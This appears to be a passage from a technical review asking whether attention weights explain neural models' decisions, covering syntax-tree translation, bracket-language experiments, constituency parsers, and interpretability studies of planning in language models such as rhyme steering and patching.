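To contradict the original weights, they shuffled them so that a different source word got the most weight, made them all equal, or removed the most-attended word and rescaled the rest. They also tried four other changes to learn more about what the decoder needed. The table gives the share of tokens that stayed the same. Function words are words like "the" and "of", and here they include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token.

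| Change at the current step | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Weights made equal | 53% | 11% |
| Most-attended word removed | 52% | 15% |
| Same token after at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| Only the most-attended word | 71% | 83% |
| Highest weight kept, the rest made equal | 86% | 86% |

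The fourth row is the main result. For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, at least one contradictory pattern gave the same token. Together these words make up about half of the system's output. The true figures must be at least as high, because Moradi and colleagues tried only three of an unlimited number of patterns. They conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions.

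Their own results for content words are more favorable to attention. The decoder kept 83% of its content words when it could read only the most-attended position, but 15% when it could read everything except that position. The highest weight therefore usually marks a position that the decoder needs when it writes a noun or a verb. Also, equal weights contradict the original pattern only weakly, since they don't single out a different word.

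Moradi and colleagues' numbers fit well with those of Vashishth and colleagues, even though one group is sceptical about attention and the other defends it. Shuffling the weights at a single step changed about three quarters of all tokens in Moradi and colleagues' system. If the weights are shuffled at every step, and each wrong token becomes the input to the next step, one would expect a BLEU score close to zero.

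When the attention weights were changed, the decoder most often kept tokens that are easy to guess from the preceding English. Among content words, it kept 88% of the occurrences of "bit", as in "a little bit", and 87% of "course", as in "of course". It also kept 94% of its end-of-sentence tokens, 85% of its commas and 82% of its uses of "the". For the end-of-sentence token, Moradi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some units in a translation model's hidden state track length. A decoder with such units can use its hidden state to determine when to stop.

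### How much did the decoder still need?

Setting all the weights to zero makes the context vector zero, so the decoder gets nothing from the source at that step. It then kept only 9% of its function words and no content words. Moradi and colleagues infer that even function words need at least a basic representation of the source. Equal weights provide one, the plain average of the source vectors, and with them the decoder kept 53% of its function words. The difference suggests that many function words depend on getting some information from the source, but not much on which positions it comes from.

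The zero-attention result probably exaggerates this need, because the decoder was never trained on a context vector of zeros and may behave strangely when given one. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each removal for this reason.

Every function word that survived zero attention was a comma. Moradi and colleagues take this to mean that the decoder is very good at predicting commas from the English alone. But these commas made up 9% of the function words, or about 8,500 tokens, and the translations contained only 8,582 commas in total. Nearly every comma therefore survived, more than under any of the three milder changes. The same would happen if a decoder with an empty context vector wrote a comma at almost every step, whatever the sentence. Their paper doesn't report what the decoder wrote in place of the other tokens, which would show which explanation is right.

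### Would brackets behave like function words?

Most brackets would probably stay the same if the attention weights were changed, because the output so far often determines a bracket, much as "lot" makes "of" easy to predict. Closing brackets may be most like the end-of-sentence token, which the decoder can write by keeping track of its own progress.

Moradi and colleagues' system wrote no brackets, and nobody seems to have repeated their test on one that does. The results for the structural tokens they did measure varied a good deal. Only 60% of full stops stayed the same when the attention weights were changed to a contradictory pattern, compared with 94% of end-of-sentence tokens, although a full stop normally comes just before an end-of-sentence token. A question mark or another clause could appear in place of a full stop, so the decoder's choice there may depend more on the source.

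(ROOT would surely survive any reasonable change to the attention weights, because it starts every tree. It is harder to predict whether the next bracket, (S or (SQ, would survive. According to Moradi and colleagues, function words often survive because the decoder relies on the English it has already written. At the second bracket, the decoder has written only (ROOT, so in this respect the bracket is more like a content word than like "the".

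However, the decoder needs very little information to choose between them. When Moradi and colleagues let the decoder read only the encoder's last state, it no longer produced most of its original words, but it still produced 98% of its full stops and 88% of its question marks. That state usually contained enough information about the end of the German sentence to produce the same mark. In a tree-writing system, several source vectors might likewise contain information about whether the sentence is a question, and moving attention from the verb to another of these positions would then not change the label. Most sentences in news text are also statements, so the decoder might still produce (S because it is the best guess.

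### The tokens that come later

For the planning claim, the most important feature of this experiment is that its changes could not affect later tokens. Moradi and colleagues changed the weights at one step, looked at the token the decoder chose there, and deliberately undid the change before going on. This made sense for their question, which was whether attention explains the current token. But it closed off the route through the decoder's state to later tokens, which a decoder that plans ahead would use.

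Suppose we move the attention at (S from "hatte" to "Katze" in the sentence about Jane's cat, and the decoder still writes (S. Moradi and colleagues' method would count this as a case where attention fails to explain the output. Yet a decoder that reads "hatte" only to prepare for "had" would also still write (S, because its choice of label doesn't depend on the verb. If the decoder writes (SQ instead, then what it read helped it choose the label, but it may also have been preparing for "had".

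This test can provide evidence about label choice, but not for or against planning. At (ROOT, the decoder has no real choice to make, so the test shows nothing there. Even if every opening bracket stayed the same under every change to its weights, the 2017 interpretation would be no weaker.

Vashishth and colleagues let the altered context vectors pass into later states, but they altered the weights at every step, including the one at which the decoder writes the verb. If "had" is missing from such a translation, the cause could be the change at the first bracket, at "had" itself, or at any step in between.

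### Recent tests

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from looking at attention patterns to removing whole attention heads and measuring the effect. Some of the latest tests of the weights themselves come from speech processing.

Papi and colleagues studied Transformers that transcribe English and Italian speech and translate between the two languages. To estimate how much each moment of a recording mattered, they blanked out random parts of it 20,000 times and measured how the model's probabilities for each output token changed. These estimates had a correlation of about 0.49 to 0.63 with the cross-attention weights, which were averaged over heads and usually over layers. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation that the two measures share, about 24% to 40%. Papi and colleagues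 instead treat the correlation itself as a proportion when they state that attention captures about half of what matters in the input.

Part of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes information from different moments before the decoder reads it. To allow for this, Papi and colleagues also blanked out the encoder's output vectors, which the decoder attends to. The correlations rose, but only to between 0.52 and 0.75.

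Some of the remaining gap could come from information that the decoder picked up earlier. Blanking out a vector removes it from every step, including those that produced earlier tokens, but a token's attention weights cover only the step that produces it. If the decoder took information from a vector at the third token and used it at the eighth, the vector would affect the eighth token without getting any weight there. Papi and colleagues don't separate this effect from others. They also excluded the beginning and end of each sentence from the comparison, so their figures don't cover the tokens most like (ROOT.

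In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) tested a fake-speech detector with a branch that attends to 13 layers of a speech model. Won removed the layers from the attention one at a time. For replayed recordings, removing a layer tended to do more damage the more attention it received (rank correlation 0.62). For synthetic voices the correlation was −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. Within the same trained network, attention was therefore faithful for replayed recordings but showed no sign of being faithful for synthetic voices.

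Won's explanation is that the system needed the attending branch only for replayed speech. Removing the branch raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic voices from 2.19% to 1.52%. Yet the attention pattern was stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between averages over different samples of the test data. The system was a classifier, not a decoder, but the result is a reason for caution about the word "consistently" in Aharoni and Goldberg's paper, because a network can repeatedly attend to the same place without using the information there.

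Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three existing criteria and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of the criteria are sufficiency, which measures how well a model's prediction holds up when only the supposedly important words are kept, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much it weakens when only those words are removed.

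Moradi and colleagues' results for function words show that the two standards can lead to different conclusions. The decoder kept 71% of these words when it could read only the most-attended position, so attention does fairly well by the first standard. The decoder also kept 52% when only that position was missing, so attention does rather badly by the second. Both results make sense if several positions contain the same useful information.

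Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on the claim being made about the model. The first bracket's attention could support two claims. If the claim is that the decoder attended to "hatte" to choose (S, we should look for an effect at (S. If the claim is that it did so to prepare for "had", the effect has to appear at "had", five tokens later. The attention could be faithful in the first sense but not the second.

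## Does correct bracketing require attention that a reader can interpret?

Aharoni and Goldberg's tree system wrote valid trees for nearly all its development sentences, and its first bracket attended to German words that seem sensible to a person. But a network can handle brackets well without having attention weights that show how it does so. Researchers have shown this using artificial languages that consist only of brackets, where anyone can work out the right answer. Parsers that write trees give similar but less clear-cut evidence.

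### Balanced brackets and the stack

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly balanced strings over one or more types of bracket. With two types, "[ ]" belongs to the language but "[ ( ] )" does not, because the square bracket closes while the round one inside it is still open. A linearised tree with its words removed is also a balanced string, in which each label is a bracket type, so only )NP can close (NP.

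With a single type of bracket, a network only needs the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. It can write a closing bracket whenever the depth is above zero. With two or more types, it also needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. The textbook method keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top one. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket can come next.

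In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) described how attention would look if a network worked this way. An opening bracket would attend to itself, and a closing bracket would attend to the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched, or to a start symbol if there is none.

| Bracket just read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Stack-like attention goes to | Closing bracket allowed next |
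|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | [ | 1 | [ | ] |
| ( | [ ( | 2 | ( | ) |
| ) | [ | 1 | [ | ] |
| ] | empty | 0 | start symbol | none |

The third row is the best test because the nearest opening bracket to ")" is "(", which is now closed, so the attention has to skip back to "[".

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. At those lengths, the second layer always matched the stack, meaning that at least one of its heads put its highest weight on the correct bracket. With two bracket types, the model made no mistakes on 93.3% of strings of 76 to 100 brackets.

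Their second model was the same except that it had no start symbol. Its attention almost never matched a stack, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where its accuracy was close to perfect. It got only 14.5% of strings with 76 to 100 brackets right, so it may have learned a shortcut that worked only at familiar lengths.

They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with no attention, which got 88.3% of the same strings right. On strings of 102 to 126 brackets, it did better than the best Transformer, with 73.2% against 58.8%. The 2017 translation decoder is also recurrent, so it could plausibly keep track of its open brackets without attention.

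### Why a matched pair has to cancel out

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked which attention patterns allow a Transformer to predict brackets perfectly. Myopic methods, in their sense, examine one part of a network at a time. They studied two-layer Transformers with a minimal first layer, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Without this restriction, a network could use more information and would have even more possible solutions.

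The main argument uses long strings. Take two strings, one starting with "[" and the other with "(", and add β matched pairs "( )" to each. The outer bracket needs "]" in the first string and ")" in the second, however many pairs we add. Suppose each pair adds a vector u to what the second layer's attention reads. The total is then v + βu, where v comes from everything else, including the outer bracket. The network rescales this total to a fixed length. If u is not zero, the result approaches u/‖u‖ as β grows, and the information about the outer bracket disappears. The network would then make the same prediction for both strings, even though they need different closing brackets. A network that predicts correctly at every length must therefore have u = 0, which means the contributions of the two brackets in a matched pair cancel out.

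Each bracket contributes a vector v multiplied by the exponential of its attention score. (The rescaling lets us ignore the step that makes the weights sum to 1.) Let o be an opening bracket, c its partner and q the closing bracket that is attending to them. The pair cancels if

exp(s(o, q)) v(o) + exp(s(c, q)) v(c) = 0

The vectors v(o) and v(c) don't depend on q. The equation can hold for every q only if the gap between the two scores is always the same, whichever closing bracket is attending. This is the balance condition:

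(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q₁) − e(q₂)) = 0

Here e is the first layer's output for a bracket, W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce the scores, and q₁ and q₂ are any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. Wen and colleagues also prove a converse, that the balance condition is sufficient for perfect prediction if the first layer's outputs are suitable and the network after the attention step is large enough.

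The condition restricts the gaps between scores but does not determine which bracket gets the most weight. It holds even when every score is zero and attention is spread evenly over the whole string. Suppose the network has read "[()" with uniform attention. If the vector for ")" is the negative of the vector for "(", the two cancel and only the vector for "[" is left, so the network can tell that "]" should come next even though its attention map is flat.

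The first layer can use uniform attention too. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing ones as −1, their average over the string is the depth divided by the length. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) uses this method in a hand-built two-layer network whose second layer has a stack-like head. Wen and colleagues prove that the second layer doesn't need such a head. They also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

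### What trained networks do

A network could in theory use any of these patterns, but in practice it might still tend to learn the stack-like one. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer, one-head Transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets from the preceding brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

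The attention maps also varied with the random starting point. Wen and colleagues compared maps from 40 starting points by summing the squared differences between their weights. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it. The average for randomly generated maps was 2.85, so the maps of two equally accurate models differed almost as much as two random maps.

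The variation was much smaller, at 0.24, when they imposed a minimal first layer with one particular set of vectors. The theorem allows many patterns in that setting, but training from different starting points led to similar ones. Other vectors and learning rates gave different patterns, most of which were still not stack-like.

Ebrahimi and colleagues may have found stack-like attention more easily because their models were larger and had four heads, any of which could show the pattern. Their result is compatible with that of Wen and colleagues, but someone who had read only Ebrahimi and colleagues would probably expect stack-like attention in any network that closes its brackets correctly.

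The accurate models hadn't learned a perfect method either, since they performed far from optimally on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing a prediction when extra balanced brackets appeared at the start of a string. The penalty brought the models closer to the balance condition and improved their accuracy on long strings.

An attention pattern can also be easy to interpret without helping the model do its task. Wen and colleagues trained some Transformers to copy a bracket string. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the attention seemed to pick out closing brackets, which doesn't help to copy a string that also contains opening ones. The network could copy each bracket through a direct connection that bypasses attention. Someone looking at the attention map might still have concluded that the network was doing something with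 closing brackets.

### One part or the whole network

Wen and colleagues also prove that setting some weights to zero in a large Transformer with random weights can very probably turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller Transformer. The same method can approximate two Transformers that do different things while leaving any one chosen weight matrix identical in both approximations. Looking at that matrix alone therefore can't show which function the network computes.

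This theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. It also doesn't rule out understanding a network by tracing how its parts work together, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict such research.

That research has recovered bracket algorithms. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained Transformers as programs and then removed every part that had little effect on the output. For one bracket type with a maximum depth of four, they got a four-line program. It attends equally to everything so far, which gives the proportions of opening and closing brackets, and then applies thresholds to them. For example, the string can end only when the two counts are equal. The attention map doesn't show these rules, because the program applies them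 after the attention step.

Their models for maximum depths of 2 and 12 weighted opening and closing brackets differently, but used more complicated versions of the same algorithm. So uneven attention doesn't necessarily indicate a different method. Their procedure failed for a maximum depth of 3.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a model trained with most of its weights set to zero. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

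*Failure by Interference* (2025) tested several ordinary language models on closing parentheses. GPT-2 Small was always right when the next token contained one or two closing parentheses, right 49% of the time with three, and never right with four. Across the models, most attention heads and neurons missed many cases in which they should have favoured a given answer, and often favoured it when it was wrong. None reliably favoured an answer only when it was right. A model can evidently get the easier cases right without any single part that a reader could identify as the bracket counter.

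### Parsers with learned and fixed attention

Parsers that write linearised trees are closer to the 2017 translation system because they attend to the words of a separate input sentence. Vinyals and colleagues describe the left-to-right movement of their parser's attention as a stack procedure learned from data, but "not quite a simple stack decoding". Their encoder read each sentence backwards, so the vector at a word also contained information about everything after it. An opening bracket could therefore depend on the whole rest of the sentence while the decoder attended to one word.

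Attention helped Vinyals and colleagues' parser learn from less data, but with enough data the parser could write good trees without it. When trained on only 40,000 sentences, the parser scored 88.3 with attention and below 70 without it on F1, which measures how well the phrases in its trees match the correct ones. A version without attention reached 90.5 when trained on about seven million automatically parsed sentences.

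Their best parser produced malformed trees for only 14 development sentences, all of which lacked proper final punctuation. Such sentences were rare in training, so the unfamiliar input may have caused the errors. The errors still suggest that punctuation can matter a good deal to a network that outputs brackets, even when it has no later words to plan.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, thought that learned attention was too narrow. They found that in 91% of sentences, the parser of Vinyals and colleagues put over 90% of its attention on a single word at more than 80% of the steps. In "The American Stock Exchange listed shares of two companies", their own version with learned attention put 0.995 of its weight on "Stock" at one step and almost none on "listed". The parser failed to end the noun phrase before the verb.

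They replaced the learned attention weights with a rule. At each step, the parser read the words at the edges of the two most recent phrases, plus the first and last words of the sentence. They built this parser on Nematus, the toolkit behind the 2017 translation system, but it wrote the trees from the bottom up, so each label came after its phrase was complete.

| Attention | Order of the tree | F1 on test sentences |
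|---|---|---|
| Learned | Top down | 87.21 |
| Learned | Bottom up | 86.52 |
| Fixed by rule | Bottom up | 88.57 |
| Fixed by rule, with headwords added | Bottom up | 88.22 |

Learned attention was evidently not the best available guide to which words mattered. But the rule also gave each selected word its own trained matrix instead of a single weight, which may explain part of the gain. Adding headwords, the central words of phrases, slightly lowered the score. Ma and colleagues suspect this was because their method often guessed the wrong headword.

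They avoided top-down trees because an opening bracket such as (NP comes before the parser has determined where the phrase ends, which makes it hard to say what the bracket should attend to. In the final version of the parser that Liu, Zhu and Shi (2018) describe in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Constituency Parsing*, the parser always attends to the next word that it hasn't yet put into the tree. For "John has a dog .", it attends to "John", not the verb, when it writes (S.

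This parser scored 91.2. The fairest comparison is with a parser that scored 90.5 using learned attention and the same kinds of extra input, part-of-speech tags and pretrained word vectors. So a parser can open a sentence correctly without attending to its main verb, though the vector at "John" may still have given it information about the verb. The same rule wouldn't work for translation, because German and English order their words differently.

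### What carries over to the translation decoder

The Dyck models use self-attention, so their brackets attend to earlier brackets in the same string. The 2017 decoder attends only to German words, so its grid of weights can't show a stack-like pattern. The balance condition doesn't apply to it either, because German words don't come in matched pairs that have to cancel.

The artificial languages also test a different decision from the one made in translation. The type of each opening bracket in a Dyck string is random, so nothing earlier can help a network predict it or plan for it. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy only on closing brackets. In translation, the choice between (S and (SQ depends on the German sentence, and on the words inside the clause as well as its shape.

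The system's ability to write valid trees is therefore no evidence that its attention at brackets is useful. Balancing brackets doesn't require a preference for verbs, so that preference needs another explanation, such as planning, label choice or a side effect of training. A messy pattern wouldn't have been evidence against planning either, because a network can perform a structured task with attention that looks random or completely flat.

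The bracket experiment closest to the 2017 one comes from mathematics. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) trained a tiny encoder-decoder Transformer to turn one balanced string into another by a known rule called the zeta map. At the first output step, its cross-attention went to the most deeply nested positions in the input. Later it tended to move right along runs of closing brackets. The mathematicians used these patterns to work out a new procedure for the zeta map and proved it correct, apart from a difference in reading direction. Attention patterns can therefore be a very good source of ideas.

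They also warn that attention patterns alone don't prove how a network works, and they tested their own network in other ways. A probe recovered the depth at each position with 84% accuracy. Blocking attention to the opening brackets hardly affected the output, but this was a weak test because those positions already received no attention.

Their decoder attends to the deepest brackets at the first step, where its output is always the same because every balanced string starts with an opening bracket. The 2017 decoder likewise always starts with (ROOT. Their decoder also has only one layer. In a standard one-layer Transformer decoder, what cross-attention reads at one step can affect only the token written at that step, and later steps receive that token but not the information behind it. If their decoder has the standard design, its attention at the first step can't have helped it prepare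 later output. The pattern is probably a side effect of what the decoder learned to do at later steps. The 2017 decoder can carry information forward in its recurrent state, so its attention to the verb could help it at later steps.

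## How has planning ahead been shown in recent language models?

In 2017, Aharoni and Goldberg inferred planning from where a decoder attended. Researchers who study recent language models can also change a model's internal vectors while it writes and check whether later words change. Many use rhyming couplets, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In some models, information about the coming rhyme is stored at the line break. A line break is a structural token, like a bracket, so these experiments are closer to Aharoni and Goldberg's claim than their use of poetry might suggest.

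### Planning or improvising?

Nainani and colleagues test for planning in two steps. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal vectors into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature makes some tokens more likely. They first look for a feature that is active early and strongly raises the probability of a token the model writes later.

In the second step, Nainani and colleagues subtract the feature from the internal vector at the early position and let the model continue. The feature counts as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later one changes, and the later token disappears. If the feature matters only at the step just before the later token, they classify the model as improvising. They give no verdict if the later token was already in the prompt or if the intervention makes the model write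 nonsense.

On this test, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, planned in 13 of 60 programming tasks that it could solve and improvised in 11. The other 36 tasks got neither label.

One of the 13 cases involves an opening parenthesis. The model was asked to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and it wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 in code. Just before it wrote the formula's first parenthesis, features favouring the later "2" were already active. With those features suppressed, the model started a recursive function call instead, never wrote the "2" and failed the task's checks.

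This looks like a structural token that depends on later output. But the earliest of these features was active at the word "find" in the task description, in the model's lowest layer, and it would be surprising if the model had settled on a formula after so little processing. Nainani and colleagues also say that some features passing their test favour several unrelated tokens along with one future token, so the "2" feature may not have been specific to "2".

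Their standard is stricter than the one needed for the bracket. Suppose the 2017 decoder reads "hatte" at its first step and carries the information forward until it writes "had". The decoder would still fail the test if the tokens in between, such as (NP and "Jane", would be the same without it.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish forward planning from backward planning. Forward planning means forming a representation of a later token at an earlier position. Backward planning means using that representation to choose the tokens in between. Aharoni and Goldberg's interpretation requires forward planning, with a representation that helps cause the later word, but not backward planning.

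### Preparation or by-product?

A model can hold information about a later token without having learned to store it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it is useless for the current one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something useful for the current token, and this happens to help later too.

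To separate them, Wu and colleagues changed how models train. Let θᵢ be the parameters as the model uses them at position *i*, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position *j*. The training signal is then a sum over pairs of positions:

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while terms with *j* > *i* encourage pre-caching by changing what the model computes now so that a later prediction improves. Wu and colleagues removed the *j* > *i* terms, a method they call myopic training. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one must have gained from pre-caching.

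They first tried this on an artificial task. The network receives random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability *p* it must output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine when the number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current output. With *p* at 10%, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.016 and the myopic network had a loss of 0.97. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. With *p* at 1%, the ordinary network still did far better, with a loss of 0.096 against the myopic network's 1.10, even though about 90% of the stored sines are never needed.

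Wu and colleagues found clear pre-caching in a model trained on synthetic data, but little in small language models such as GPT-2 trained on ordinary text. Pre-caching means computing features that don't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. The GPT-2 result favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features that help predict the next token are also the ones most useful later. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B.

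If the 2017 decoder attended to the verb at (ROOT, that attention is unlikely to be a breadcrumb, because the decoder needs nothing from the source to write (ROOT. It could be pre-caching, or it could result from what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, whether or not it helps there.

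Rofin and colleagues measured each source in a Transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such a network represents the state of most squares, including squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next. For those squares, they estimated how much each part of the training signal had helped to form the representation:

| Part of the training signal | 95% interval for its influence |
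|---|---|
| Current prediction | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 2.93 to 9.91 |

In the Othello network, pre-caching contributed something, but circuit sharing probably contributed more. This supports the suspicion that a decoder might attend to the verb at (ROOT only because it reuses a circuit that is useful at other steps. The 2017 system is recurrent and the Othello network isn't, so the proportions could be quite different there.

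### What can researchers read from a structural token?

A simpler approach is to try to predict what the model will write next from its internal vectors at one position. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) did this at paragraph breaks in Llama-3.2-3B in *Parascopes*. They count information about a coming paragraph as evidence of planning if it can be decoded before the model writes the paragraph. This definition is weaker than the others because it doesn't require the information to have any effect.

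They used two decoding methods. One copies the internal vectors at the paragraph break into a fresh run of the same model with an empty prompt, and lets it write. The other is a probe that maps the vectors to a summary vector, which a separate model turns into text. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph that the model had actually written:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
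| Empty prompt, nothing copied | 0.20 |
| Vectors copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Probe | 0.55 |
| Model writes the paragraph again with the full context | 0.82 |

The vectors at the break were about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. But some of this information could be the topic of the whole document, because the original prompts gave a title and a list of topics, which the empty and five-token runs lacked. The probe got at least a related subject area in 76% of cases, but shared details with some supporting facts in only 3%.

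Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at where the information appears, using 20 texts in which Gemma-2-9B moved from one topic to another. Text decoded from tokens shortly before the break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The document's general subject can't easily explain such a sudden rise. In a companion experiment, though, the prompt named both topics in order, so the model only had to look up the next topic when it reached the break.

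Specific words are harder to predict from a single position. *Where's the Plan?* checks its rhyme experiments with probes trained on ordinary text to predict the token a fixed distance ahead. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on several tasks and measured how much a model's processing of the prompt has in common with its state at each later token. They first compressed each set of internal vectors into a code from a fixed list. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

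I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. For strings from an artificial grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was only about a fifth of its value for the first token. In the other main task, the model received a shuffled list of links between numbered points and had to write a route from a start to a goal. The mutual information stayed high along the route. On short routes, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

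Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. In short puzzles, an ordinary model's processing of the prompt had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct route it didn't write as with the decoy. In long puzzles the ratio was only 1.45.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The difference between the tasks may partly reflect how much the prompt determines the output. A grammar allows many continuations, so there may be little to know in advance about the tenth token, whereas a list of links nearly determines the route. Translation is more like route-finding, since the German sentence determines much of the English. The decoder's state at the first bracket could therefore have high mutual information with the rest of the translation even if the decoder never uses that information.

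In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for 60 random guesses of people's heights, separated by commas, and used regression to predict later guesses from the models' internal vectors. At the commas, the regression could predict the next number to some extent even from the early layers. At the numbers, the early and middle layers mostly reflected the current number, and information about later numbers appeared in the later layers. Predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead.

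Predictions of later numbers from the vectors at commas became more accurate as the list went on. By the end, these vectors accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the number that came eight tokens later for Llama, and close to 100% for Qwen. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model follows its plans more closely once the context consists mostly of its own output.

I would expect some of that rise without planning.

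The models always picked their most likely next token. This often makes a language model repeat itself, and a repeating list is easy to predict from any point in it. Each regression was fit to only 69 lists, with several thousand numbers in each vector, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on lists left out of the fit. They also did not change the vectors at the commas to see whether the later numbers changed.

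### Changing the rhyme

The best-known intervention comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. As Maar and colleagues recount it, the prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

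When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, dropping the comparison with a starving animal. The researchers could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by adding a feature for it. These results meet both parts of the definition of planning, because the model holds information about a specific later word and that information affects what it writes.

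Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat them. They therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight", using 85 lines per family to prepare the intervention and 20 to test it. For each pair of families, they subtracted the average internal vector at the end of one family's lines from the average for the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, which is called steering.

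Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the original one. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether steering had changed the whole line and not just its ending, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the model supply the last word again. It chose the intended rhyme family more often than chance. After steering, it chose the new family about as often as it had chosen the original one without steering, so the middle of the line was leading towards the rhyme.

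The effect also appeared over a shorter range in question answering, where steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, though it requires looking only a token or so ahead.

In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme effect to two attention heads. They ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs from a steered run, a method called patching. The scores below show how strongly the model favoured the steered ending over the original one where the two diverge. A negative score means it still favoured the original.

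| Original ending | Steered ending | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day and the night | ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

The last column is the change from patching divided by the change from full steering, which in the first row is 7.21 divided by 8.08. Patching two heads out of hundreds therefore produced most of the effect, although in the last couplet it didn't make the new ending more likely than the original. Four couplets are a small sample, and Maar and colleagues chose positions where steering made a large difference.

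The two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They do so at every token of the second line, but they affect the choice of token only at some positions, usually towards the end. The attention pattern looks the same at all positions, so without the patching experiment, a reader couldn't tell from the attention map where the model was using its information about the rhyme.

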